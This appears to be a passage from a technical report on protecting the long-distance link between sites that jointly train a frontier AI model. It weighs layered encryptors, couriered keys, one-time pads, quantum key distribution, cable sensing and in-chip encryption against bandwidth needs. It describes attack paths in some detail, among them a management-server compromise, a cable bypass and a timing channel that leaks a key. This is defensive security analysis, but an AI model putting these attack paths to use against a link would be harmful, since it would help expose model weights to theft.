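An attacker who takes over a single management server that can change the settings of both encryptors could defeat them together. The Russian foreign intelligence service used this approach on a large scale in 2020 by inserting malicious code into Orion, a network management product from the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds then sent the code out in properly signed updates, which about 18,000 customers installed. From these, the attackers chose roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies for further intrusion.

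If Orion or a similar tool had managed both layers of an encrypted link, using devices from different companies would not have protected it, and neither would adding more layers under the same server. The NSA's requirement for separate administrators therefore helps only if they also use separate tools. A laboratory that lets the same AI agent configure both encryptors effectively has one administrator.

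An operator who installs new firmware on the inner and outer encryptors on the same night risks introducing a problem in both. Waiting a week or two between the updates gives the operator time to notice odd behavior in the first device, but it also leaves any known flaw in the second unpatched for longer.

The simplest way to defeat both encryptors is to run a cable around them, from the unencrypted network straight to the equipment that lights the fibre. This takes physical access but no passwords. Staff at the receiving site would notice if their encrypted traffic stopped, but they might not notice an unencrypted copy leaving on a spare wavelength. A third encryptor in the same cabinet would not make this harder, because the cable could bypass it too. The SL5 draft's rule that two authorised people always be present does make it harder, and locked cabinets with different keyholders would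 make it harder still.

### Intruders behind the encryptors

Everything so far concerns the path between the two inner encryptors. An attacker who controls a training machine at site A can send false gradients to site B through correctly working encryptors, and adding more encryptors would not prevent this.

The link exposes each site to the other's weaknesses. If each of two sites has a 5 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year, independently of the other, the chance that at least one suffers an intrusion is 9.75 per cent. With five sites it is 23 per cent. (The 5 per cent is invented.)

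Much of this extra risk of theft comes from the copies of the model, not from the link. Data parallelism puts the whole model at every site, so a thief can target the easiest one, even if couriers carry all the updates. The link adds risk because an intruder at the weaker site can use it to quickly reach and attack machines at the stronger one, or to move the weights to a site where they are easier to smuggle out.

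An intruder might not need a second foothold if the state has also tapped the fibre. The intruder could make a training machine delay its burst of traffic slightly to signal a 1 and send it on time to signal a 0. At one bit per 20-second training step, the machine could leak a 32-byte encryption key in about 85 minutes, and finer timing would leak more. Another packet encryptor would pass the delay along unchanged, but encrypting the whole optical channel would hide it.

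### The case for layering all the same

In 2012 the NSA demonstrated Fishbowl, a mobile phone system that encrypted each classified call twice. The agency reasoned that an attacker would need two independent failures, and it has approved two layers of commercial encryption for classified data ever since. It has strong reasons to get this right, because its own government's secrets are at risk.

The agency's confidence is still hard to apply to a training link. It publishes no figures on how often one or both layers have failed, and the absence of a known disaster proves little. A typical government link also carries far less data than a training link, and a thief who broke into one might get a few documents instead of a complete model.

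The known cases are more direct evidence. The altered Juniper firewalls and the old Cisco devices that leaked their memory were each a failure of a single company's product. In both cases, a second encryptor with different software and its own keys would have given the customer a good chance of keeping its data secret. The public record over-represents this kind of case, because investigators can find a flaw in one product without knowing what else the attacker had. But these were real weaknesses in equipment that organisations trusted, and one of them went unnoticed for three years.

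The NSA can also test a layered design by asking its own codebreakers to defeat it, a test no private developer can match.

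## What can be added beyond a second encryptor?

A third encryptor does little against a problem it shares with the first two, so a developer usually gets more from protections that work differently. These can change where the keys come from, guard the cable, hide the traffic pattern, or move the encryption inside the chips that train the model.

### Keys carried by courier

A developer can send a key by courier instead of letting the encryptors agree on one over the tapped fibre. Staff at site A generate 32 random bytes, enough for one AES-256 key, and load them into the encryptor there. Two people carry a copy to site B in a tamper-evident device and load it into the other encryptor. A breakthrough against elliptic curves or lattices then does not help an attacker who has only tapped the fibre. This is attractive while officials will not say which algorithms are weak. According to Martin,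 even Britain's NCSC learned of the new discovery through classified channels, which most private buyers cannot use.

With MACsec, the carried key can replace public-key agreement. One device creates a session key, encrypts it under a key derived from the carried one, and sends it to the other device. With IPsec, a 2020 extension to the standard adds the carried key to the usual Diffie–Hellman exchange. The devices put the result of the exchange and the carried key through a one-way function to get the keys for the data, so an attacker needs both inputs to derive those keys.

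Mixing the courier-delivered key with a public-key exchange is safer than using that key alone. A thief who steals the key from a MACsec device can decrypt all the session keys, and therefore all the traffic, recorded since the courier delivered it. With mixing, the thief also has to break the public-key exchange. The NSA's two-layer package permits pre-shared keys for MACsec, and the agency's companion rules on symmetric keys also permit the IPsec mixing method.

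Use weakens a pre-shared key only slowly, because the key only protects or helps create the session keys, which the devices still replace about once an hour. Operators replace the pre-shared key mainly to limit the damage from a theft. If they do so monthly and erase the old one, someone who seizes an encryptor in June cannot use its contents on traffic from May. Between replacements, both devices can automatically replace the key each night with a one-way hash of it and delete the original. A thief then cannot recover the keys from earlier days, but can calculate every later key until a courier brings a new one.

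Couriered keys are easy to manage for a small network. Five sites that all link to one another form ten pairs, which need 20 keys if each link has two layers of encryption. Enough keys to change all 20 daily for a year take up about 234 kilobytes. NCSC's August 2025 white paper, *Quantum networking technologies*, describes pre-shared keys as workable in some controlled environments but difficult to manage at scale. A handful of guarded sites whose staff already travel between them is close to the most controlled environment a private operator can have.

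Most of the remaining risk comes from people. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, sold key lists to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. The Soviets could read roughly a million messages without having to break the encryption. A developer should therefore use different key generators and couriers for the two layers. Firmware updates still depend on digital signatures, which hand-carried link keys do not replace.

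### One-time pads

Even with a carried key, the link relies on AES. A one-time pad removes that reliance by using a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts 1101. The message was 1011 if the pad was 0110, or 0000 if the pad was 1101. Each of the 16 possible four-bit messages corresponds to exactly one of the 16 possible pads, and all the pads are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns only the message's length, regardless of computing power. Claude Shannon published the proof in 1949 and also showed that any system with this property needs at least as much key as data.

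A 2 TB gradient therefore needs a 2 TB pad. If two sites each send the other a gradient every 20 seconds, a month of training needs 520,000 TB of pad, or about 17,000 disks of 30 TB. Couriers would need the same number of disks to deliver the gradients themselves.

Couriers can deliver a one-time pad weeks before the sites need it. The gradients then cross the fibre in milliseconds, so the sites can synchronise at every step, which is an advantage over sending the updates themselves by courier. But the pad fills as many disks as the updates would, and an attacker who secretly copies those disks on the road can later decrypt whatever they intercept on the fibre.

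Making the pad is also hard, because the sites would need 1.6 terabits of true randomness every second. Generators based on quantum measurements might help, since the NCSC notes that they could in theory work much faster than conventional ones. Stretching a short random seed with AES would also produce enough bits, but that would be AES encryption again. No part of the pad can be used twice. Soviet suppliers duplicated some pad pages during the Second World War, and as a result American and British codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

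The one-time pad does not detect tampering, so the sites also need one-time authentication tags. For packets of 9,000 bytes, these increase the amount of pad used by only about 0.2 per cent.

For ordinary training, this is a lot of trouble to protect against a failure of AES, the part of the system least likely to fail. But it is practical for small volumes. If a site sent 1 GB a day, a single 30 TB disk would be enough for 82 years.

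### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is meant to supply fresh keys without relying on couriers or on the difficulty of mathematical problems. It sends a random key as single particles of light, and the encryptors then use that key with an ordinary cipher such as AES.

In the original scheme, site A sends each bit as a photon with either upright or diagonal polarisation, chosen at random. Site B chooses at random which of the two to measure, and the sites then keep only the bits for which their choices matched. An eavesdropper also has to guess how to measure each photon. Half the guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess disturbs the photon so that site B gets the wrong bit half the time. Measuring and resending every photon would therefore cause errors in a quarter of the bits they keep. The sites compare a sample of these bits and discard the key if they find too many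 errors.

The same physics limits the distance. An amplifier cannot copy a single photon faithfully, so the huts along an ordinary route are no help. At a loss of 0.2 dB per kilometre, a source that sends a billion photons a second would deliver:

| Length of fibre | Share of photons that arrive | Photons received |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 in 100 | 10 million a second |
| 300 km | 1 in a million | 1,000 a second |
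| 500 km | 1 in 10 billion | One every 10 seconds |
| 1,100 km | 1 in 10²² | One every 300,000 years |

Newer schemes do better by having photons from both ends meet at a station in the middle. In 2023 researchers in China used one over 1,002 km of very clear fibre, with specially cooled detectors. They produced 0.0034 bits of key a second, so one AES-256 key would have taken about 21 hours.

Working networks use relays instead. China's line between Beijing and Shanghai, about 2,000 km long, opened in 2017 with 32 stations. Suppose a relay shares the key 1011 with site A and 0110 with site B. It sends site B 1101, which has a 1 wherever the two keys differ. Site B flips the bits of 1101 wherever its own key has a 1 and gets 1011. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the key, but the relay knows it. A route from Wisconsin to Atlanta would need about a dozen such stations, each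 as sensitive as the encryptors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of an intrusion in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one intrusion along the route that year would be about 11 per cent.

Relays are one of five objections in NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*. The agency also objects to the special equipment and dedicated fibre, which are expensive and hard to patch. The other three concern security:

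- **Authentication.** QKD cannot verify who sent the photons. The sites still need a pre-shared key or public-key signatures for that, as they do with Diffie–Hellman.
- **Validation.** The laws of physics apply to an ideal device, and real ones differ. The NSA cites several published attacks, including one from 2008 that exploited detectors for 0 and 1 which were most sensitive at slightly different moments. By shifting the photons' arrival times, an attacker could learn about the bits without measuring them.
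- **Denial of service.** A tap that an ordinary encrypted link would tolerate makes the QKD devices throw away their keys.

*NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the NSA's October 2026 statement keeps its 2020 position against QKD and adds that a certified system can become less secure after deployment. The NCSC will not support QKD for government or military use and tells other sectors not to rely on it alone.

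Supporters of quantum key distribution (QKD) argue, as the Center for the Study of the Presidency and Congress' *Quantum Cryptography* does, that its security rests on the laws of physics instead of mathematical assumptions. The NCSC accepts that QKD offers provable security, given a model of how the devices operate. HEQA Security's *Why the NIST & NSA’s Stance on Quantum Cryptography is Wrong* argues that Russia and many other regions treat the technology as essential. HEQA has a commercial interest, and other governments' enthusiasm is not evidence that the devices are secure.

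A better argument for quantum key distribution is that an attacker has to defeat the authentication while the photons are in transit. An attacker who forges a signature ten years later still learns nothing about old keys, whereas a recorded Diffie–Hellman exchange stays vulnerable indefinitely. The events of late 2026 make this protection more valuable than it looked when the NSA first gave its verdict.

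Even so, couriers provide nearly the same benefit as QKD to a developer with a few sites. If the developer distrusts public-key signatures, couriers have to carry an authentication key anyway, and they can easily carry another 32-byte key with it. Between two campuses less than 100 km apart, which need no relay, a developer might reasonably mix a QKD key with the carried one. Across 1,100 km, the relays add more risk than QKD removes.

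### Guarding the cable itself

A protected distribution system makes the cable hard to reach, or raises an alarm when someone tries. The usual design puts the fibre in steel conduit with sealed joints, often buried or encased in concrete, and relies on regular inspections. The alternative is an alarmed line, where sensors replace some of the inspections.

Operators can use the fibre itself to detect activity near the cable. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument sends laser pulses down a spare strand, and tiny irregularities in the glass reflect a little of the light. Vibration stretches the glass slightly and changes the reflection. The time the light takes to return gives the position of the vibration, often to within about 10 metres. Operators can recognise digging, a vehicle, or someone lifting a manhole cover, so they have a chance to intervene before anyone touches the fibre.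 Loss measurements can show a tap only once it is in place, and they often miss it.

The number of false alarms is a problem on long routes. An 1,100 km cable has 110,000 sections of 10 metres. If each produced one false alarm a year, the operator would get about 300 a day, from farm machinery, roadworks and trains. At the same rate, a 2 km campus cable would produce about one every two days. A campus guard can also reach the spot in minutes, while the nearest technician on a rural route may be hours away. Each instrument covers perhaps 50 to 100 km, so the long route would need 11 to 22 of them, mostly in the unstaffed huts that also need protection.

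At an assumed $500 per metre, hardened conduit from Wisconsin to Georgia would cost $550 million, under 2 per cent of the estimated capital cost of Microsoft's two Fairwater sites. The bigger obstacles are getting permission to dig along the whole route, which could take years, and then inspecting every kilometre of it. Hardened conduit also does little to protect against a technician with a key to an amplifier hut.

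Sensing may be more useful for keeping a long link running. A warning that an excavator is working near the cable gives the operator a few minutes to move traffic to another route or save a checkpoint.

### Sending at a constant rate

Padding and dummy packets can hide the traffic pattern completely if the outer encryptor always sends packets of one size at a constant rate. The extra bandwidth this requires depends on how uneven the real traffic is.

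Suppose the training machines send each 2 TB gradient in a 5-second burst at 3.2 terabits per second, then compute for 15 seconds. To hide the bursts, the encryptors could send 3.2 terabits per second constantly, which is four times as much traffic. Or they could spread each gradient over the full 20 seconds at 800 gigabits per second. This needs no extra capacity, but the sites would have to arrange their work so they could keep computing while the update arrived. On dark fibre, the developer has already paid for the capacity, so the main expense of the first option is additional transmitters and encryptors.

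A compromised outer encryptor could still leak by varying the timing, but it receives only data that the inner one has already encrypted. The operator also has to keep the traffic rate fixed after the training run stops, because a drop in traffic would reveal when it ended.

### One-way devices

A data diode is a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can physically travel back. Organisations use diodes to bring data into a secret network without opening a way out.

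Synchronisation needs traffic in both directions. A developer could install one diode each way, but together they would form a two-way link that an intruder could use like any other. A simple device between the two networks could still provide some protection by accepting only blocks of numbers in the exact format of a gradient. An intruder could then send false gradients but could not log in to machines at the other site or probe them with malformed packets.

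Diodes also prevent the receiver from requesting a lost packet again, so the sender has to include spare information in advance. For every ten packets, it can send an eleventh that combines their bits, which lets the receiver rebuild any one that goes missing. This adds 10 per cent to the traffic, and the transfer still fails if a longer run of packets is lost. Diffie–Hellman cannot run over a diode either, because both sides have to send messages, so the encryptors would need pre-shared keys.

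Diodes suit the traffic around a training link better than the link itself. Training data can enter a site through one diode. Another can carry the encryptors' logs out to a network where staff watch for intrusions, and that network has no way to send the encryptors commands.

### Encryptor software with a proof

States often break into security devices through a bug in how the software handles unexpected input. Testers can try only some of the possible inputs. With formal verification, engineers write down precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does this for every input, and a separate program checks the proof. A proof of memory safety, for example, would rule out bugs that make a device send back pieces of its memory.

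Mozilla has used verified cryptographic code in its Firefox browser since 2017, but verifying a whole system was long impractical because it took so much work. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should reduce the work, and an encryptor's packet handler is a smaller thing to verify than a whole kernel.

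A proof covers only what the engineers specified. Researchers had formally proved the security of the handshake in WPA2, the usual encryption for Wi-Fi, before Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it in 2017. They replayed one of the handshake's messages, which made a device install the same key again and restart its packet counter, so the keystream repeated. The key stayed secret, as the researchers had proved, but nobody had modelled when a device should install it.

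Verification also doesn't protect against a microphone near the circuit board, or a supplier who ships different software from what it verified. The fastest encryptors process packets in fixed circuits, so engineers would have to verify the chip design as well. And if both suppliers adopt the same verified library, a mistake in its specification affects both layers. One verified encryptor and one with a completely separate design would be a better pair than two that rely on the same proof.

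### Encryption that ends inside the accelerator

None of these measures stops someone from running a cable around both encryptors or taking over the computer that feeds them. Encrypting the data inside the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the training) helps with both. The chip at site A encrypts its gradients before sending them, and only a chip at site B can decrypt them. The host computers, the network and the two inline encryptors handle only ciphertext.

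Thiergart and colleagues already require this kind of protection inside weight enclaves. Each accelerator keeps its keys in a dedicated component that the host cannot read. It also has an identity key, built in during manufacturing, that lets it prove to a distant chip that it is genuine. Before decrypting incoming data, the accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory, and it may restore that access only after encrypting everything again.

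Applied between sites, this would be a third layer of encryption, which an intruder would have to attack in a different place. An intruder who controls a host at site A could not read the gradients, and could not forge new ones because the host does not have the key for the authentication tags. The intruder could still delay or delete the gradients, or give the chip bad training data.

Encryption would be little work for each chip. If 100,000 chips shared an 800-gigabit-per-second link, each would have to encrypt only 8 megabits per second. A more awkward problem is that some networks reduce traffic by adding gradients together in the switches. Switches can't do this if they can't decrypt the gradients, so the chips would have to add them instead.

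Current chips do not fully meet the requirement. According to the SL5 draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers used an attack named TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected areas of this kind on Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and was placed between the processor and its memory. They could then also undermine the checks that prove an Nvidia GPU is running in its protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a Red Zone should make difficult, but a dishonest technician might manage it.

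Approved programs that are each harmless alone can still leak weights together. One might copy weights into a buffer, and another might send the buffer's contents over the network. Current chips cannot prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the user to trust the main processor and that checks the order in which the chip runs its tasks. Another option is to combine many operations into a few large programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. A developer could do that without the chip maker's help, though it would complicate the training software.

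Every chip in such a system would probably come from one manufacturer, so someone who stole that company's root keys could impersonate any of the chips. The inline encryptors would still guard against this, because they come from other companies and use other keys. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, so an AI developer that wants them by 2028 or 2029 has to get them into designs already in progress.

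## How much data must cross between sites, and can encryptors carry it?

When two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model together and synchronise every 10 seconds, each sends the other about 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s). The fastest encryptors with publicly confirmed high-level approval carry only 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each. A developer can still encrypt the link by dividing the traffic among many devices, so reaching the required speed mostly means buying enough of them.

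### The traffic of ordinary data parallelism

The GPUs at each site first add up their gradients. The site then sends only the total over the long link, even if it has tens of thousands of GPUs.

The sites then usually combine their totals by a method called ring all-reduce. Suppose four sites form a circle, and each divides its gradient into four equal parts. In the first round, each site sends one part to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on in the next round. After three rounds, each site has the finished total for one of the four parts. Three more rounds carry the finished parts around the circle until every site has all of them. Each site has then sent six parts, or one and a half gradients.

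With *N* sites, there are *N* − 1 rounds of adding and *N* − 1 rounds of passing on, and in each round a site sends 1/*N* of the gradient. If the model has *P* parameters and each value takes *b* bytes, a site sends

2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *P* × *b* bytes per step

Dividing this by the step time *t* gives the average rate. With two sites, the first part of the formula equals 1, so each site sends one gradient. With more sites it rises toward 2 but never reaches it, so adding a twentieth site barely changes how much the other nineteen must send.

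If two sites train a one-trillion-parameter model and exchange gradients at 2 bytes per value, each site sends 2 TB, or 16 terabits, per step. With a 10-second step, that requires 1.6 Tb/s in each direction. A ten-trillion-parameter model with the same step time needs 16 Tb/s. Using 32-bit gradients would double both rates.

These are averages over the whole step, and the peak is higher. The GPUs produce gradients only in the second phase, which takes roughly two-thirds of the step. If the sites exchange data only during that phase, an average of 1.6 Tb/s means a peak of 2.4 Tb/s.

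The training software also affects what crosses the link. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's runs on 100,000 GPUs in several nearby buildings, where 11.3 per cent of all traffic crosses between buildings. Each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the model and collects the other slices when it needs them. Some of those slices are in other buildings, so the weights themselves cross between buildings at every step.

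For two sites, this method can produce about as much traffic as exchanging gradients, but it is far more dangerous on a tapped link because an eavesdropper who decrypted a single step would have the whole model. If each site keeps a full copy instead, only gradients cross the link, and the gradients from a single step are of little use to a thief. Full copies take more memory, but the extra memory is worth it when a state may have tapped the link.

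### Epoch AI's design for 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a much larger case. In its scenario, 23 sites in the eastern United States share 10 gigawatts of computing. Each is near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre joins them in a ring. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for about 100 days, with a step every 4.8 seconds. Each link in the ring carries about 6,000 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction. By comparison, MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200 Tb/s.

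The figure is 3,750 times the 1.6 Tb/s of the smaller example. The larger model accounts for a factor of 72, and the shorter time allowed for sending the data accounts for the remaining factor of about 52. Epoch AI wants synchronisation to add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, even if every GPU sits idle while it happens, so it allows only a quarter of a second. Sending the data takes 0.19 seconds, compared with 10 seconds in the example, and the signal needs another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. The number of sites hardly affects the result, because each site divides what it sends between its two neighbours, so each link carries slightly less than one gradient each way.

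Epoch AI acknowledges that it is pessimistic to assume the GPUs sit idle during the exchange, since the sites can start exchanging the first gradients while the GPUs calculate the rest. If the sites could spread the exchange over the entire step, each link would carry about 230 Tb/s, 1/26 of the rate with idle GPUs.

Even at 6 petabits per second, the network would cost an estimated $410 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The estimate covers laying the fibre and buying the switches, but not encryption. Each pair of fibres in this design carries 51 Tb/s, so the ten-trillion-parameter example would need less than a third of one pair's capacity.

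### How much distance slows training

Developers have trained frontier models across more than one site, though they rarely say how far apart the sites were. Lockwood quotes the head of Google Cloud saying that Gemini was trained across multiple sites, and notes that OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5.

The clearest public measurement over a long distance comes from NVIDIA, which reported in 2025 that it had trained a 340-billion-parameter model first on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The sites are about 1,000 km apart, with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. The split run kept over 96 per cent of the single-site speed because its software cut the exchange into small pieces and sent them while the GPUs were still computing. NVIDIA sells both the chips and the software, so it had a reason to choose a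 favourable case, and 3,072 GPUs are few by current standards. The gradient was also only 680 gigabytes at 16 bits. Assuming a 10-second step, the link would have carried about 540 Gb/s each way.

A simulation at Corning, which makes optical fibre, produced a very different result. In *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) simulated training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 8,192 H100 GPUs in two data centres. Training took about 26 times as long with 1,000 km between the sites as with 300 metres. On the older A100, it took about four times as long, because that chip computes more slowly and more of the delay overlaps with computation. Doubling the link's capacity in a smaller simulation made almost no difference, so the slowdown came from the delay.

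The two results can both be right. In the simulation, the data centres synchronise each layer of the model separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and a round trip over 1,000 km of fibre takes 10 milliseconds. If the sites waited for one layer's exchange to finish before starting the next, they would wait about a second per step. That would make a 50-millisecond step about 20 times as long, but it would add at most 10 per cent to a 10-second step.

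Very large runs have long steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) reports an average step of about 20 seconds at Meta. NVIDIA's measurement is probably the better guide for such runs, as long as the link has enough capacity and loses few packets.

When capacity is short, a developer can divide the model between the sites instead of copying it. In pipeline parallelism, site A holds the first half of the layers and site B the second half. Site A sends its intermediate results forward, and site B sends the corresponding error signals back. With a batch of 60 million tokens and layers that pass on 16,384 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, about 2 TB crosses in each direction, the same as the gradient of a one-trillion-parameter model. The pipeline traffic depends on batch size and layer width, not on the total number of parameters. If the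 developer makes the model ten times larger by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts design, the gradient grows to 20 TB, but the pipeline traffic stays at 2 TB.

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on clusters of H100s. When they cut the capacity between clusters to a sixteenth of what the GPUs could use:

- A 17-billion-parameter model without experts trained 28 per cent faster with data parallelism between the clusters than with a pipeline.
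- A 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts trained 49 per cent faster with the pipeline.

These models are small, but the biggest current ones mostly use a mixture of experts, so the second result may matter more. Pipelines also leave chips idle while they wait for data from the other site. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment with Huawei's Ascend chips in several data centres that cut the share of time chips sat idle by up to 79 per cent. A two-site pipeline also has a security advantage because neither site holds the whole model. The intermediate results sent between sites are still sensitive, though, and need the same encryption as gradients.

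### The speed of available encryptors

Commercial chips can encrypt at several hundred gigabits per second or more. AMD sells programmable chips with built-in blocks that each encrypt up to 400 Gb/s, and device makers can use them to encrypt whole optical channels or to run MACsec or IPsec. Juniper's Express 5 router chip handles 28.8 Tb/s in total and can run MACsec on its ports, so one router could in principle encrypt the traffic in the ten-trillion-parameter example.

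The SL5 draft requires a module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which rules out much of this equipment. NIST's list of validated modules shows that Juniper's Express 5 module received its certificate in September 2026, but as a "software-hybrid" module, a type that normally reaches only Level 1 or 2. Ciena's WaveLogic 5 Extreme modem, which encrypts optical channels, received a hardware certificate in October. The list does not give security levels, so a buyer has to check each certificate.

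One product line that clearly qualifies is the CN series from the Australian company Senetas. NIST's *Certificate #4869* covers it at Level 3, with speeds up to 100 Gb/s. These encryptors can also disguise traffic patterns. Their approved encryption modes include some that do not detect tampering, so the operator has to choose GCM. The certificate carries the caveat "Interim Validation", a label NIST introduced to shorten its queue by reviewing laboratories' reports less fully.

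Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes an NSA-certified Type 1 MACsec device for information up to Top Secret and beyond, with a speed of "up to 200 Gbps (aggregate)". The aggregate speed is the total for both directions, so the device carries up to 100 Gb/s each way.

General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* describes a faster competitor, the ES400 module, which carries 400 Gb/s each way. Two modules fit in a chassis one rack unit high. The company built the module to meet the NSA's specification but does not appear to have announced its certification.

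| Equipment | Speed each way | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AMD encryption block | 400 Gb/s | Depends on the finished device |
| Senetas CN9100 and CN9120 | 100 Gb/s | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 |
| Viasat KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | NSA Type 1 |
| General Dynamics chassis with two ES400 modules | 800 Gb/s | Designed for NSA Type 1; no certification announced |

### How many encryptors a link needs

To carry 1.6 Tb/s with 100 Gb/s devices, a developer needs 16 of them side by side. The SL5 draft requires two in series, which makes 32 at each end and 64 for the link. With 800 Gb/s chassis, eight would be enough. The same calculation for the other cases gives these totals per link, without spares:

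| Case | Rate each way | 100 Gb/s devices | 400 Gb/s devices | 800 Gb/s devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 10-second step | 1.6 Tb/s | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| Ten trillion parameters, 10-second step | 16 Tb/s | 640 | 160 | 80 |
| Epoch AI's design, exchange spread over the step | 230 Tb/s | 9,200 | 2,300 | about 1,150 |
| Epoch AI's design as published | 6,000 Tb/s | 240,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

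In practice the developer needs somewhat more than 16 devices of exactly 100 Gb/s, because the extra headers and tags make every packet slightly larger. Sending at the peak rate of 2.4 Tb/s would take 24.

The traffic also has to spread evenly across the encryptors. Networks usually assign each connection to one path by a fixed rule. Li and colleagues found that such a rule can keep overloading some paths, because training produces relatively few connections, each very large. If one of the 16 encryptors gets twice its share, the whole exchange can take twice as long, because every GPU has to wait for the last data to arrive.

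The network can instead spread individual packets over all the paths, but then they can arrive too far out of order for the encryptors' sliding window. At 100 Gb/s, about 1.4 million packets of 9,000 bytes pass every second. If two routes between the same pair of encryptors differ by 200 km, a packet on the longer one arrives a millisecond late, about 1,400 places behind. A common default window is 64 packets, so the encryptor would discard valid packets. The operator can avoid this by enlarging the window or giving each pair of encryptors a single route.

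### Added delay and lost packets

Encryptors add too little delay to notice when training over 1,100 km. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in fibre, so a route of that length takes at least 5,500 microseconds one way. Thales, which sells the Senetas devices under its own name, says the CN9120 adds less than 2 microseconds. Data passes through four encryptors between the sites, so they add at most 8 microseconds in total, the same as 1.6 km of fibre.

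Lost packets are more serious. RDMA, the fast transfer method that training clusters use, commonly responds to a lost packet by resending it and everything sent after it on that connection. On a long link, a lot of data is already in transit before the sender detects the loss. With an 11-millisecond round trip, a single connection running at 100 Gb/s would have nearly 140 megabytes in transit.

Li and colleagues simulated this for 100,000 GPUs. They raised the delay on each link from 50 microseconds to 1,000, equivalent to about 200 km of fibre, with and without the loss of one packet in 5,000:

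| Method used between buildings | Extra time per step, no loss | Extra time per step, with loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 7% | 30% |
| Pipeline parallelism | 10% | 93% |

A good fibre link loses far fewer packets than that. Epoch AI estimates about one resent packet per synchronisation in its 23-site design, which would add a millisecond. But an attacker can cause losses deliberately by altering packets, which the receiving encryptor then discards. A state with equipment on the route could slow a training run considerably by altering one packet in several thousand.

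Spare packets, like those sent over a data diode, help against packet loss, but stronger encryption does not. Li and colleagues suggest considering spare packets for links longer than about 20 km. The encryptors carry them like any other packets.

### When an encryptor stops

Each stream of data passes through an inner and an outer encryptor at each end of the link, and these four devices form a lane. An encryptor that fails closed stops traffic in its own lane but not in the others. If one of 16 lanes stops, the link keeps fifteen-sixteenths of its capacity. If the link had only two lanes of 800 Gb/s, the same fault would halve its capacity.

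A few spare lanes make a large difference. Suppose each encryptor is out of service for one day in a thousand, independently of the others, and the run needs 16 working lanes for full speed:

| Lanes installed | Encryptors | Share of time below full speed | In a 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 6.2% | 45 hours |
| 17 | 68 | 0.2% | 1.5 hours |
| 18 | 72 | 0.005% | 2 minutes |

Viasat similarly promises 99.999 per cent uptime for installations with a spare device, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. None of these figures covers a fault that affects all the lanes at once, such as a bad update or an expired certificate. A developer can reduce that risk by updating one lane at a time.

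Encryptor faults would also be rare compared with other faults in a large run. If each of 72 encryptors failed once a year, one would fail about every five days. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Restarting the whole job takes about 10 minutes at that scale, which leaves only 44 per cent of the time for useful training. They divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so when a machine fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, the time lost per failure fell to 3 minutes and useful training time rose to 80 per cent.

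That system waits 60 seconds before treating a machine as failed. If traffic moves to a spare lane within that time, the GPUs would wait and the run would continue. After a longer break, one site might carry on alone while the other fell behind. To catch up, the second site would need the latest weights and optimiser state from the first. Sending those 12 to 14 TB would take a little over a minute at 1.6 Tb/s and would put a full checkpoint on the link. A developer worried about theft should configure the system so that both sites stop and wait instead.

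### Why approved devices are slower

Engineers approved the standard for 100-gigabit Ethernet in 2010. ViaSat (2017) announced the first NSA-certified encryptor for that speed in March 2017, almost seven years later.

The step to 400 Gb/s encryptors has taken longer. The 400-gigabit standard dates from December 2017, and General Dynamics Mission Systems (2022) announced an NSA contract to develop an encryptor for that speed in May 2022. The company's *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) said that the NSA had certified the smallest model in the family and that the 100 and 400 Gb/s modules would "soon follow". Three years later, the company's training course covers the two smaller models but not the 400 Gb/s model, the ES400. The NSA may have certified the ES400 without an announcement, but a developer planning a link cannot rely on that.

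FIPS certificates can also take years. NIST validated the H100 GPU's module in July 2026, nearly four years after the chip went on sale. Ciena began selling the WaveLogic 5 Extreme in 2020, six years before it received its current certificate, and has since released a successor that is twice as fast. But a security module in NVIDIA's new Vera processor received its certificate in November 2026, the year the processor launched. A developer that wants approved encryptors by 2028 should therefore ask suppliers now which products are already in testing.

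### Why more devices do not bring more trust

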